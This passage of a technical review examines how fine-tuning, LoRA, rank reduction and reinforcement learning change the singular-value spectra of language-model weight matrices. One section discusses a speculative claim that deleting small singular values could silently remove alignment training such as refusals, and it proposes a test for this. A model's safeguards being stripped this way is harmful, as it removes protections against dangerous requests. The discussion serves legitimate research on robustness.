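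The exact sizes of the terms seem to matter less. In *Spectral Surgery*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the singular values of trained LoRA updates but kept their singular directions. They used gradients from 128 examples to decide which terms to strengthen or weaken, and kept the sum of each matrix's singular values fixed. As a control, they strengthened and weakened terms at random.

On four benchmarks with two models, none of the three gradient-based rules beat the random control in more than four of the eight comparisons. One rule raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on commonsense questions from 74.0% to 78.4%, while the random control reached 74.3%. The same rule lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a test of following precise instructions from 59.0% to 17.3%, while the random control reached 59.7%. The random changes never moved a score by more than 0.7 points. A model can therefore tolerate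 considerable inaccuracy in the sizes of these terms, although some changes greatly reduce its performance.

### When an intruder appears

A small addition to a matrix only adjusts the existing singular directions slightly. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculated how large it must be to produce an intruder. Suppose we multiply LoRA's trained addition by a strength s, so that s = 1 is the model as trained and s = 2 doubles the addition. The calculation predicts an intruder once s reaches

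s\* = θ̄ / ((α/r)σ₁(BA))

The denominator, σ₁(BA), is the largest singular value of BA, which is the size of the addition's largest term. The numerator, θ̄, is the size a new term needs to stand out from the original matrix. If s\* is below 1, the trained model should already have an intruder dimension.

The value of θ̄ depends on all the singular values of W₀:

θ̄ = 1/√D(z), with D(z) = φ(z)[cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z] and φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

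The sum runs over the p singular values σᵢ, c is the matrix's shorter side divided by its longer side, and z is just above the largest singular value. For a square matrix, c = 1 and θ̄ = 1/φ(z). The derivation assumes the new term's directions are unrelated to the original ones. It extends the earlier result for pure noise, in which a signal about half as large as the top of the noise band can produce an outlier.

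Take a square matrix with 1,000 singular values, the largest of which is 10, and set z to 10.1. If the other 999 all equal 1, θ̄ is about 9.5. If the singular values are evenly spaced between 0 and 10, θ̄ is about 3.7. In the second matrix, a new term much smaller than the largest existing term can become the top direction because it combines with many existing terms that are nearly as large as the largest.

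Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 LoRA additions to seven models, a total of 9,840 matrices. They increased s until one of the top ten directions had a similarity below 0.5 with every original direction. The prediction was within a factor of two of the observed threshold for 82% of the matrices. Intruders typically appeared at strengths lower than predicted by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

This success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting the same threshold for every matrix, the median for that LoRA addition, was within a factor of two for 83%. However, finding the median requires the measurements one wants to predict. A simpler rule suggested by Shuttleworth and colleagues' work, that the new term must exceed the largest original singular value, succeeded for 71% and ranked the matrices slightly better. The choice of z also matters, since moving it from 0.01% to 3%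 above the largest singular value typically changed θ̄ by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in the five main models.

A second version of the formula, which ignores isolated large singular values, erred in the opposite direction. Xie and Alanwar averaged the two versions after seeing their results and reached 98%. On six LoRA additions that other people had trained, and that played no part in the choice to average, the average was within a factor of two for 99.7%. Engineers can compute θ̄ before fine-tuning because it depends only on the original weights.

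The threshold explains why full fine-tuning produces so few intruders. Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data as their LoRA models. The changes spread over roughly 385 directions per matrix in Qwen and 345 in Llama. The largest new term was typically only 0.5% of the size needed for an intruder in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama. LoRA has to fit its changes into at most r directions, so individual terms grow much larger.

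Models also differ in how easily they acquire intruders. With the same training recipe and a rank of 256, intruders appeared in 91% of Mistral-7B's matrices, 8% to 17% of Qwen's and Llama's, and none of OLMo-2's. Halving the learning rate lowered Mistral's share to 27%. The number of intruders therefore depends on the original spectrum and the training settings as well as the task.

### Equal size with different effects

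Xie and Alanwar also tested whether additions above the threshold do more harm than equally large ones below it. They doubled the strength of LoRA's addition in Mistral-7B and divided the matrices into those predicted to be above the threshold and those predicted to be below it. They applied the addition to one group at a time, keeping the total norm the same for both. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they changed the matrices above the threshold, but only to 39 when they changed those below.

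However, the two groups of matrices differ greatly in size. Of Mistral's 224 matrices of this kind, 221 were above the threshold, so the same total change was spread over 221 matrices in one case and concentrated in three in the other. Damage in many layers can accumulate, whereas even a very large change to three matrices may have a limited effect. The test on Qwen was more balanced, with 143 matrices above the threshold and 53 below. Perplexity rose by 4.20 for the matrices above the threshold and 2.69 for those below, a ratio of about 1.6. The two groups could also differ in which layers or types of matrix they contain, so even this test doesn't isolate the effect of intruders.

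Xie and Alanwar separated size from direction more cleanly by testing artificial additions to about 24 Qwen matrices. They made five different additions to each matrix, all with a norm of 2θ̄. Some additions contained a single term, and others spread the norm over several terms.

| Addition | Result as its strength increases |
|---|---|
| One term in random directions | Intruder in every matrix, at a median s of 0.50 |
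| Several terms in random directions | Intruder at about three times that strength |
| One term along top original directions | No intruder at any strength |
| Several terms along top original directions | No intruder at any strength |
| One term along lower-ranking original directions | New outlier at s of about 0.50, but no intruder |

The single random term reached the threshold exactly where the formula predicts, since half of 2θ̄ is θ̄. Spreading the norm over 16 random directions makes each term a quarter as large as the single term, so the first intruder should appear at four times the strength. It appeared at a somewhat lower strength because any of the 16 terms could cross the threshold first.

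The last addition in the table greatly increases the singular value of an existing direction, moving it to the top of the ranking. The algorithm does not count this direction as an intruder because it still resembles an original one. A matrix can therefore change drastically without acquiring an intruder. The test recorded only the singular vectors, not the model's behaviour, so the additions without intruders may still be harmful.

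Xie and Alanwar next limited the size of LoRA's addition to each Mistral matrix to 70% of that matrix's threshold. This reduced the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.71 to 1.77. It also recovered about half of the accuracy lost on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, without lowering accuracy on mathematics problems. But scaling all the additions by one factor, chosen to match the average limit, did equally well within the noise. Halving the learning rate reduced the rise in perplexity further, to 1.12. The benefit therefore came mainly from shrinking the additions overall, and the thresholds of individual matrices added little.

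### Whether intruders depend on the choice of coordinates

Wang, Gu and Huang object to defining intruders by cosine similarity, because the similarity between singular vectors can change when the network's function does not. In their example, the first matrix of a small network has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Swapping the two hidden neurons, together with their output weights, doesn't change the network's outputs. But it swaps the two coordinates of each of the first matrix's output directions, so none of the new directions has a similarity above 0.74 with any of the old ones.

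The example reorders the neurons in only one of the two matrices. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights and adjusts them gradually, so each neuron keeps its place. Applying the same reordering or rotation to both matrices would leave all the similarities unchanged. The objection would matter for a comparison of two separately trained networks, but it does little to undermine a comparison of one network before and after fine-tuning.

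Rescaling neurons is a more serious problem, because it can change the similarities even when it applies to both matrices. Suppose the original matrix is diag(3, 1), and fine-tuning changes its rows to (3, 0) and (3, 1). The top output direction of the new matrix has a similarity of at most 0.73 with any original direction. Multiplying the first neuron's input weights by 10 in both versions and dividing its output weights by 10 does not change the function a ReLU network computes, but it raises the highest similarity to 0.995. With a threshold of 0.8, the algorithm would find an intruder before the rescaling but not after it.

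The number of intruders therefore depends partly on arbitrary scales, so comparing counts across models or matrix types is risky. Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning is safer because both started from the same weights with the same scales. Kim's finding that public models need little rescaling also suggests that extreme cases are rare. Shrinking an intruder has real effects on behaviour in any coordinates, but under a different scaling Shuttleworth and colleagues might have shrunk a different term.

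Wang, Gu and Huang propose defining intruders by subspaces. They keep the largest original singular directions, enough to account for a chosen share of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm, and call a new direction an intruder if almost none of it lies in the span of those directions. They describe this definition as unaffected by reordering neurons, but in general that is true only if both matrices are reordered in the same way, which also leaves the cosine similarities unchanged. In their example, the top direction accounts for more than 99% of the squared norm. If we keep only that direction, swapping the neurons in one matrix reduces the share of the new top direction that lies in the retained space from 100% to 55%.

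Their definition also treats the smallest original directions as noise, so a change along one of them can count as an intrusion even though the direction was already there. To test this definition, they removed the part of LoRA's addition whose output lay outside the retained space. This often restored some of the lost performance on other tasks. But it also made the addition smaller, and Xie and Alanwar's experiment with uniform scaling found that shrinking the addition was enough to reduce forgetting.

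## Small singular values after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

LoRA can add a term whose singular value is larger than almost all of those in the original matrix. Some other kinds of training barely change the terms with the largest singular values, and some researchers have concluded that this training works by changing the terms with small ones.

That conclusion can mean several things, each of which needs its own test. To test whether the weight change lies along the bottom directions, researchers can decompose the change. To test whether it has to lie there, they must confine training to other directions and see whether training fails. To test whether the bottom directions already mattered, they must delete those directions before training starts.

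### Two results that seemed to conflict

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) reported in *The Truth is in There* that deleting small singular values can make a language model more accurate. Their method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), keeps only the largest SVD terms of one weight matrix and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For each model and task, they tried different matrices, layers and numbers of terms on 20% of the data, then tested the best choice on the remaining 80%. They mainly searched the feed-forward matrices, where early experiments had shown the largest gains.

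| Task | GPT-J | GPT-J with LASER | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B with LASER |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CounterFact | 13.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 37.6% |
| FEVER | 50.2% | 56.2% | 59.3% | 64.5% |
| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1% | 38.3% | 44.8% | 63.4% |
| Gender from a biography | 70.9% | 97.5% | 75.5% | 88.4% |
| HotPotQA | 19.6% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 17.2% |

CounterFact is used here to test true facts, such as an actress's native language. FEVER tests whether a model can tell if a claim is true, and HotPotQA contains open-ended questions. The larger gains are unlikely to be luck, because they were measured on questions not used in the search. Reducing several layers of GPT-J instead of one raised its CounterFact accuracy further, to 29.2%.

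The deleted terms still had some use. Removing them raised GPT-J's perplexity on its own training text from 4.8 to 4.9 or 5.0, depending on the matrix. In the biography task, its loss rose from 3.86 to 4.20 even though its accuracy improved. Deleting small terms from early feed-forward layers made GPT-J worse on CounterFact, and deletion began to help only around layer 20.

Sharma and colleagues also kept only the small terms, to find out what they contributed. On questions that the model had answered correctly only after LASER, it gave either a wrong answer of the right type or a common word such as "the". They suggest that the large and small terms produce conflicting answers, and that combining them yields a common word. LASER mostly corrected answers about facts that appeared rarely in the training data.

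Deleting these small terms from a single matrix nearly doubled GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact, so they had a large causal effect, but a harmful one. Small terms can also contain noise. Staats and colleagues trained networks on data with some wrong labels and found that deleting small singular values and shrinking large ones significantly improved performance on new data.

The year before LASER, Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022) found in *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization* that deleting small singular values can hurt performance. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on STS-B, a task that involves rating how similar two sentences are. They then sorted each matrix's singular values into ten groups by size and deleted one group at a time from every layer. Deleting the smallest tenth lowered the score about as much as deleting the second-largest tenth.

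Their remedy, Fisher-weighted SVD, gives more weight to errors in rows of the matrix that affect the task more. It minimizes

Σᵢ Iᵢ‖Wᵢ − Ŵᵢ‖²

where Wᵢ is the i-th row, Ŵᵢ is its approximation, and Iᵢ is the sum of the row's squared gradients, averaged over the training data. The method multiplies each row by √Iᵢ, truncates the SVD of the result, and divides the rows by √Iᵢ again. If W = diag(3, 1) and the two rows have scores of 1 and 100, the weighted matrix is diag(3, 10), so truncation now removes the direction with the larger original singular value.

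Hsu and colleagues arrange the weight matrix so that each row holds the weights applied to one input coordinate. A weight's gradient is its input multiplied by the gradient at its output, so the row score reflects both the size of the input and how sensitive the loss is to the outputs. But all the weights in a row share one score, so the method cannot favour one output direction over another.

The next table shows BERT's scores with only 33% of the SVD terms kept in each transformer layer. The GLUE average covers seven language-understanding tasks, including STS-B and MNLI.

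| Version of BERT | STS-B | MNLI | GLUE average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned, uncompressed | 88.5 | 84.7 | 84.1 |
| Plain truncation | 26.8 | 35.6 | 42.9 |
| Fisher-weighted truncation | 68.6 | 52.8 | 59.4 |
| Plain truncation, then more fine-tuning | 85.7 | 82.8 | 80.1 |
| Fisher-weighted truncation, then more fine-tuning | 87.0 | 83.0 | 82.2 |

Weighting helped a lot immediately after truncation, but further fine-tuning closed most of the gap between the two methods.

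Despite their apparent conflict, the results of LASER and of Hsu and colleagues could both hold for the same model. Hsu and colleagues cut every layer at once and reported whatever damage resulted, whereas LASER cuts one matrix or a few, and its search keeps only the cuts that help.

### Departures at both ends of the spectrum

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow proposed a different reconciliation, in which whether small singular values matter depends on the timing of fine-tuning. They first examined the spectra of three pre-trained models: BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. Pythia's feed-forward matrices and Llama's gate and up-projection matrices had outliers at both ends of the Marchenko–Pastur band. The singular values of the attention-output matrices mostly fell within the band.

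Staats and colleagues then asked whether the outlying directions correspond to anything in the data. They computed the activation covariance of each layer's inputs and found its eigenvectors, which are the directions along which the inputs vary independently of each other. For each input direction vₖ of the weight matrix, they recorded its best match among the eigenvectors fⱼ:

Oₖ = maxⱼ(vₖ·fⱼ)

In one of BERT's up-projection matrices, this overlap exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and dropped considerably inside the band. For random directions in BERT's 768 dimensions, the best match would be only about 0.12.

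A high overlap is strong evidence that training shaped a direction but weaker evidence that the direction is important, because the formula counts a match with any eigenvector, including one along which the inputs hardly vary.

Staats and colleagues tested the directions more directly by deleting them from Pythia. For one type of matrix at a time, they removed a tenth of the singular values in every layer and measured how much perplexity rose on text from books. Deleting the largest tenth raised perplexity the most in every type. In the query, key and value matrices, the increase shrank steadily as the deleted singular values got smaller, as expected if larger singular values matter more. In the up- and down-projections, however, deleting the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than deleting tenths from the middle.

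Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values changes the weights least, yet it does more harm than deleting those in the middle.

### How a small singular value can carry more information

The version of the paper published at NeurIPS in 2025 adds a linear random-matrix model. Staats and colleagues use it to explain how, even in a single linear layer, directions with small singular values can carry more information than directions with larger ones.

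Suppose the layer should learn a map W\* and training minimizes the squared error. The gradient is proportional to (W − W\*)Σ, where Σ is the covariance of the inputs. Along an input direction v with variance λ, the error (W − W\*)v therefore shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is training time. Training quickly corrects the directions with large input variance and leaves the others near their random starting values for a long time.

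Suppose a randomly initialized matrix has four times as many rows as columns. Its singular values then lie between 0.5 and 1.5 in suitable units, by the Marchenko–Pastur formula. Suppose also that the inputs have a variance of 100 along one direction, and the best gain for that direction is 0.2. Training lowers the gain to about 0.2, which is below the initial range. Deleting this term causes a mean squared change in the output of 0.2² × 100 = 4. Deleting a term in the middle of the range, with a singular value of 1 and an input variance of 0.01, causes a change of only 1² × 0.01 = 0.01.

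Here the more important term has the smaller singular value, because training reduced it. In a large square matrix, the random band reaches down to zero, so no outlier can lie below it. Staats and colleagues make the same point, noting that training can shrink a direction in a non-square matrix relative to the others. Llama's key and value matrices, which are not square, also had outliers below the band.

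Pythia's training history only partly fits this simple example. If large input variance alone determined the order of learning, the low outliers should appear early. The top directions did align with the activation covariance within the first 1,000 updates, but in the feed-forward matrices the smallest directions gained significant overlap only in the later stages of the 143,000-update run. The example also assumes a single layer with fixed inputs, while in a real network a layer's inputs change as earlier layers learn.

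### Deleting before and after fine-tuning

Staats and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning using BERT and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They deleted a tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning. Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning made no detectable difference, since the final accuracy stayed within the error bars from five random seeds. Deleting the smallest tenth after fine-tuning cut accuracy sharply.

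The largest tenth of the singular values mattered in both versions, and removing it after fine-tuning left accuracy close to chance. According to the published version, the smallest tenth can be the third most important of the ten after fine-tuning.

Staats and colleagues conclude that small singular values matter mainly after a model has been fine-tuned. This would explain why Hsu and colleagues, who fine-tuned before deleting the small values, found them important, while Sharma and colleagues, who deleted them without further fine-tuning, found them dispensable.

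However, the two versions also differ in that only a model that loses singular values before fine-tuning can use fine-tuning to repair the damage. Hsu and colleagues found that plain truncation lowered BERT's STS-B score from 88.5 to 26.8, and that more fine-tuning brought it back to 85.7, although two thirds of the SVD terms in its transformer layers were still missing. The BoolQ result may therefore reflect the chance to recover as much as any change in what the small singular values do.

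The conclusion also doesn't fit Pythia, whose smallest feed-forward singular values mattered more than the middle ones even without fine-tuning. A cleaner test would keep the original bottom terms of a fine-tuned matrix and remove only the change that fine-tuning made along them. If accuracy fell to its level before fine-tuning, the new ability would depend on that change. If accuracy hardly fell, deleting the bottom tenth would do harm mostly by removing what was there before fine-tuning.

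### The suggestion about alignment

In a February 2025 preprint, Staats and colleagues also warned that deleting small singular values might undo a model's alignment, the training that makes it behave as its developers intend, for example by refusing dangerous requests. If so, an engineer compressing a model could remove a safeguard without noticing any loss on ordinary tests.

The experiments do not test whether deleting small singular values removes alignment, because they measured perplexity and task accuracy but not refusals, honesty or any other behaviour that alignment training targets. The argument is indirect. Alignment can lower performance on some tasks, so deleting small singular values might raise scores by removing the alignment. But GPT-J, which made the largest gain on CounterFact under LASER, is a pre-trained model without alignment training, so removing alignment cannot explain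 its improvement.

The word "alignment" no longer appears in the abstract of the published version. The suggestion could still be true, and it is fairly easy to test. Researchers could delete the directions with the smallest singular values from a model that refuses dangerous requests, then compare the change in its refusals with the change after random deletions of the same size. They would also have to check the model's general ability, because a badly damaged model may stop refusing only because it can no longer process the request.

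### Reinforcement learning away from the top directions

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has a model attempt problems and rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as a program's tests. It can improve reasoning considerably. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that it does so by changing the weights outside the top singular directions, while supervised fine-tuning changes the top directions.

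They compared matrices before and after each kind of training. One measure was the angle between the spaces spanned by the old and new top singular directions. Another was the relative change in the singular values, ‖σ(W₊) − σ(W₀)‖/‖σ(W₀)‖, where σ(W) is the list of singular values of W, and W₀ and W₊ are the original and trained matrices. If the singular values go from (10, 1) to (10.1, 1), the relative change is about 1%.

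Zhu and colleagues found that, in Qwen models of several sizes, reinforcement learning rotated the top singular directions only slightly and left the singular values almost unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning altered both much more. In one comparison, two models trained separately from Qwen3-14B-Base, one with each method, performed equally well in mathematics, so the difference does not simply mean that reinforcement learning achieved less. The same pattern appeared in models trained to use tools and in models trained on human preferences, so it does not require automatically checked rewards.

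The size of the update could explain much of this result. Zhu and colleagues use a theorem that limits the rotation of the top k directions to about ‖ΔW‖/(σₖ − σₖ₊₁), where ‖ΔW‖ is the largest singular value of the change. If a matrix has singular values 10 and 1, an update of size 0.1 can rotate the top direction by at most about 0.6 degrees, regardless of the update's direction. We should therefore expect small rotations from any small update. Scaling the supervised update down to the norm of the reinforcement learning update would show whether the two also differ in direction.

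Their theory also predicts small updates. Each step of reinforcement learning keeps the model's new answer probabilities close to the old ones. If a step changes them by a KL divergence of at most K, and the curvature along the update is at least μ, the update's length is at most about √(2K/μ). With K = 0.0005 and μ = 0.1, the limit is 0.1. This bound does not determine the update's direction. Zhu and colleagues propose that the structure of the pre-trained model steers the update toward directions of low curvature. Measuring curvature in such models required too much computation, so they used a substitute.

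#### Principal weights

Zhu and colleagues instead use a set of "principal weights". To find them, they rebuild a matrix from its top singular terms and mark the positions of the largest entries. They then check which stored weights changed during training. Reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for supervised fine-tuning. The weights that did change were principal weights less often than chance would predict.

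Rounding makes this evidence harder to interpret. The models store weights in bfloat16, a number format whose gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the number. A change of 0.0001 alters a stored weight of 0.01 but is rounded away in a weight of 0.1, which needs a change of about 0.00024 to move to the next value. Principal weights tend to be large, so rounding alone would make updates seem to avoid them. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity vanished. They think rounding amplifies a real tendency for updates to avoid principal weights, and the optimizer does keep its running averages at higher precision. But comparing stored weights cannot separate that tendency from the effect of rounding.

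Principal weights also differ from top singular directions, and an update can avoid every principal weight while responding only to the top input direction. For example, the matrix with rows (6, 8) and (0.8, −0.6) has a top singular term with rows (6, 8) and (0, 0), and both principal weights lie in the first row. Adding (0.06, 0.08) to the second row changes neither principal weight, but the added row is parallel to the top input direction, (0.6, 0.8).

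Even a direct count of singular directions would need to be compared with what a random update would produce. Suppose the top 10% of input directions and the top 10% of output directions count as principal. A random update would have 81% of its squared size outside both sets and only 1% in the part that connects top inputs to top outputs. This is why most updates lie largely outside the top directions, even without any preference for the other directions.

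#### Runs from the same starting model

Which weights change depends on the starting model. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement-learning runs that began with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, of the weights changed by at least one run in a pair, 55 to 60% were changed by both. If the runs had changed weights independently, the overlap would have been 37 to 47%.

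They tried to show that the model's structure causes this consistency. In two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, they rotated the value and output matrices or reordered the attention heads in ways that preserve the model's function. After training, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance level in the altered layers and stayed high in the other layers.

This result may have a simpler explanation. Reordering the heads moves every weight to a new position, so even if training made exactly the same changes to the same heads, a comparison by position would find little overlap. Rotating a value matrix also mixes its weights but leaves its singular values unchanged. To show that the structure steers training, one would have to undo the rotation or reordering before comparing. Without that step, the intervention shows that the footprint depends on the coordinates, but not that it depends on the singular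 values.

#### Training only some of the weights

Experiments that restrict training provide more persuasive evidence. Zhu and colleagues froze part of a model during reinforcement learning and tracked how far its answer probabilities moved from the original. When they trained only the half of the weights they had marked as principal, the probabilities moved slowly and the model performed markedly worse. When they trained the non-principal weights and those of small magnitude, together about 70% of the total, the probabilities moved much as they did in full training and the model reached a similar accuracy.

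This shows that reinforcement learning can succeed without changing large principal weights, much as REVIVE showed that a model can store new facts without using the top singular directions. It also suggests that training only the principal weights works poorly. But principal weights are only an indirect guide to singular directions, so this does not establish that a successful update must lie along the bottom singular directions.

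The experiments provide even less evidence about whether the bottom directions mattered before training. Suppose a matrix has singular values 10 and 0, and training raises the second to 0.5. The change lies entirely along the bottom direction, which still ranks last, and the model's new skill may depend on it. But deleting that direction from the original matrix would have changed nothing, because its singular value was 0.

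Supervised fine-tuning does not always disturb the top directions severely. In Xie and Alanwar's fully fine-tuned models, the new terms were typically far too small to produce intruder dimensions. The contrast with reinforcement learning therefore depends on both the kind of training and how far each run moves the weights.

### Starting adapters from the top or the bottom

Two variants of LoRA appear to test directly whether fine-tuning should use the top or bottom singular directions. PiSSA starts the adapter from the r largest SVD terms of the original matrix and freezes the rest. MiLoRA starts it from the r smallest terms, aiming to preserve the matrix's main content.

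Both methods split the chosen terms between the adapter's two matrices. With the usual equal split,

B₀ = UᵣΣᵣ^(1/2) and A₀ = Σᵣ^(1/2)Vᵣᵀ

where Uᵣ and Vᵣ contain the chosen output and input directions and Σᵣ their singular values. The frozen matrix is W₀ − B₀A₀, so the model's function is unchanged at the start. For a gradient G and learning rate η, the first step of plain gradient descent changes the full matrix by approximately

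−η(UᵣΣᵣUᵣᵀG + GVᵣΣᵣVᵣᵀ)

The singular values therefore scale the step. If the top terms have singular values near 10 and the bottom ones near 0.1, PiSSA's first step is about 100 times as large as MiLoRA's for gradients of equal size. Under Adam, which largely cancels the size of the gradient, the ratio is closer to 10, the square root of 100. At the same learning rate, the two methods therefore differ in step size as well as in whether they train the top or bottom directions.

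Much of the benefit of such methods seems to come from larger weight updates. In *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute the gains from starting with singular directions to these larger updates, not to knowledge in the chosen directions. Their alternative, LoRAM, starts from fixed orthogonal directions unrelated to the original matrix's SVD and uses the original weights only to set their scale. It matched or outperformed the SVD-based methods across their benchmarks. An adapter's success therefore does not show that its starting directions were important in the original model.

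The adapter also doesn't have to stay in the directions where it starts. Training changes both A and B, so an adapter that starts along the bottom directions can move toward the top ones, and the reverse. To test whether learning requires certain directions, researchers would need to restrict the adapter's directions at every step, as REVIVE does for edits.

Zhu and colleagues compared PiSSA with ordinary LoRA in reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 200 steps, at three ranks and three learning rates, and tested it on two sets of competition problems. They repeated the comparison on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a different mathematics test. PiSSA gave no clear advantage, and at the higher learning rates it often collapsed earlier than LoRA.

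They take the collapses as evidence that reinforcement learning has to avoid the top directions. PiSSA's larger effective steps could also explain the collapses, especially since these appeared at high learning rates. Running PiSSA, MiLoRA and randomly oriented adapters with updates of equal norm would distinguish these explanations. If PiSSA still collapsed first, the top directions would be the likely cause.
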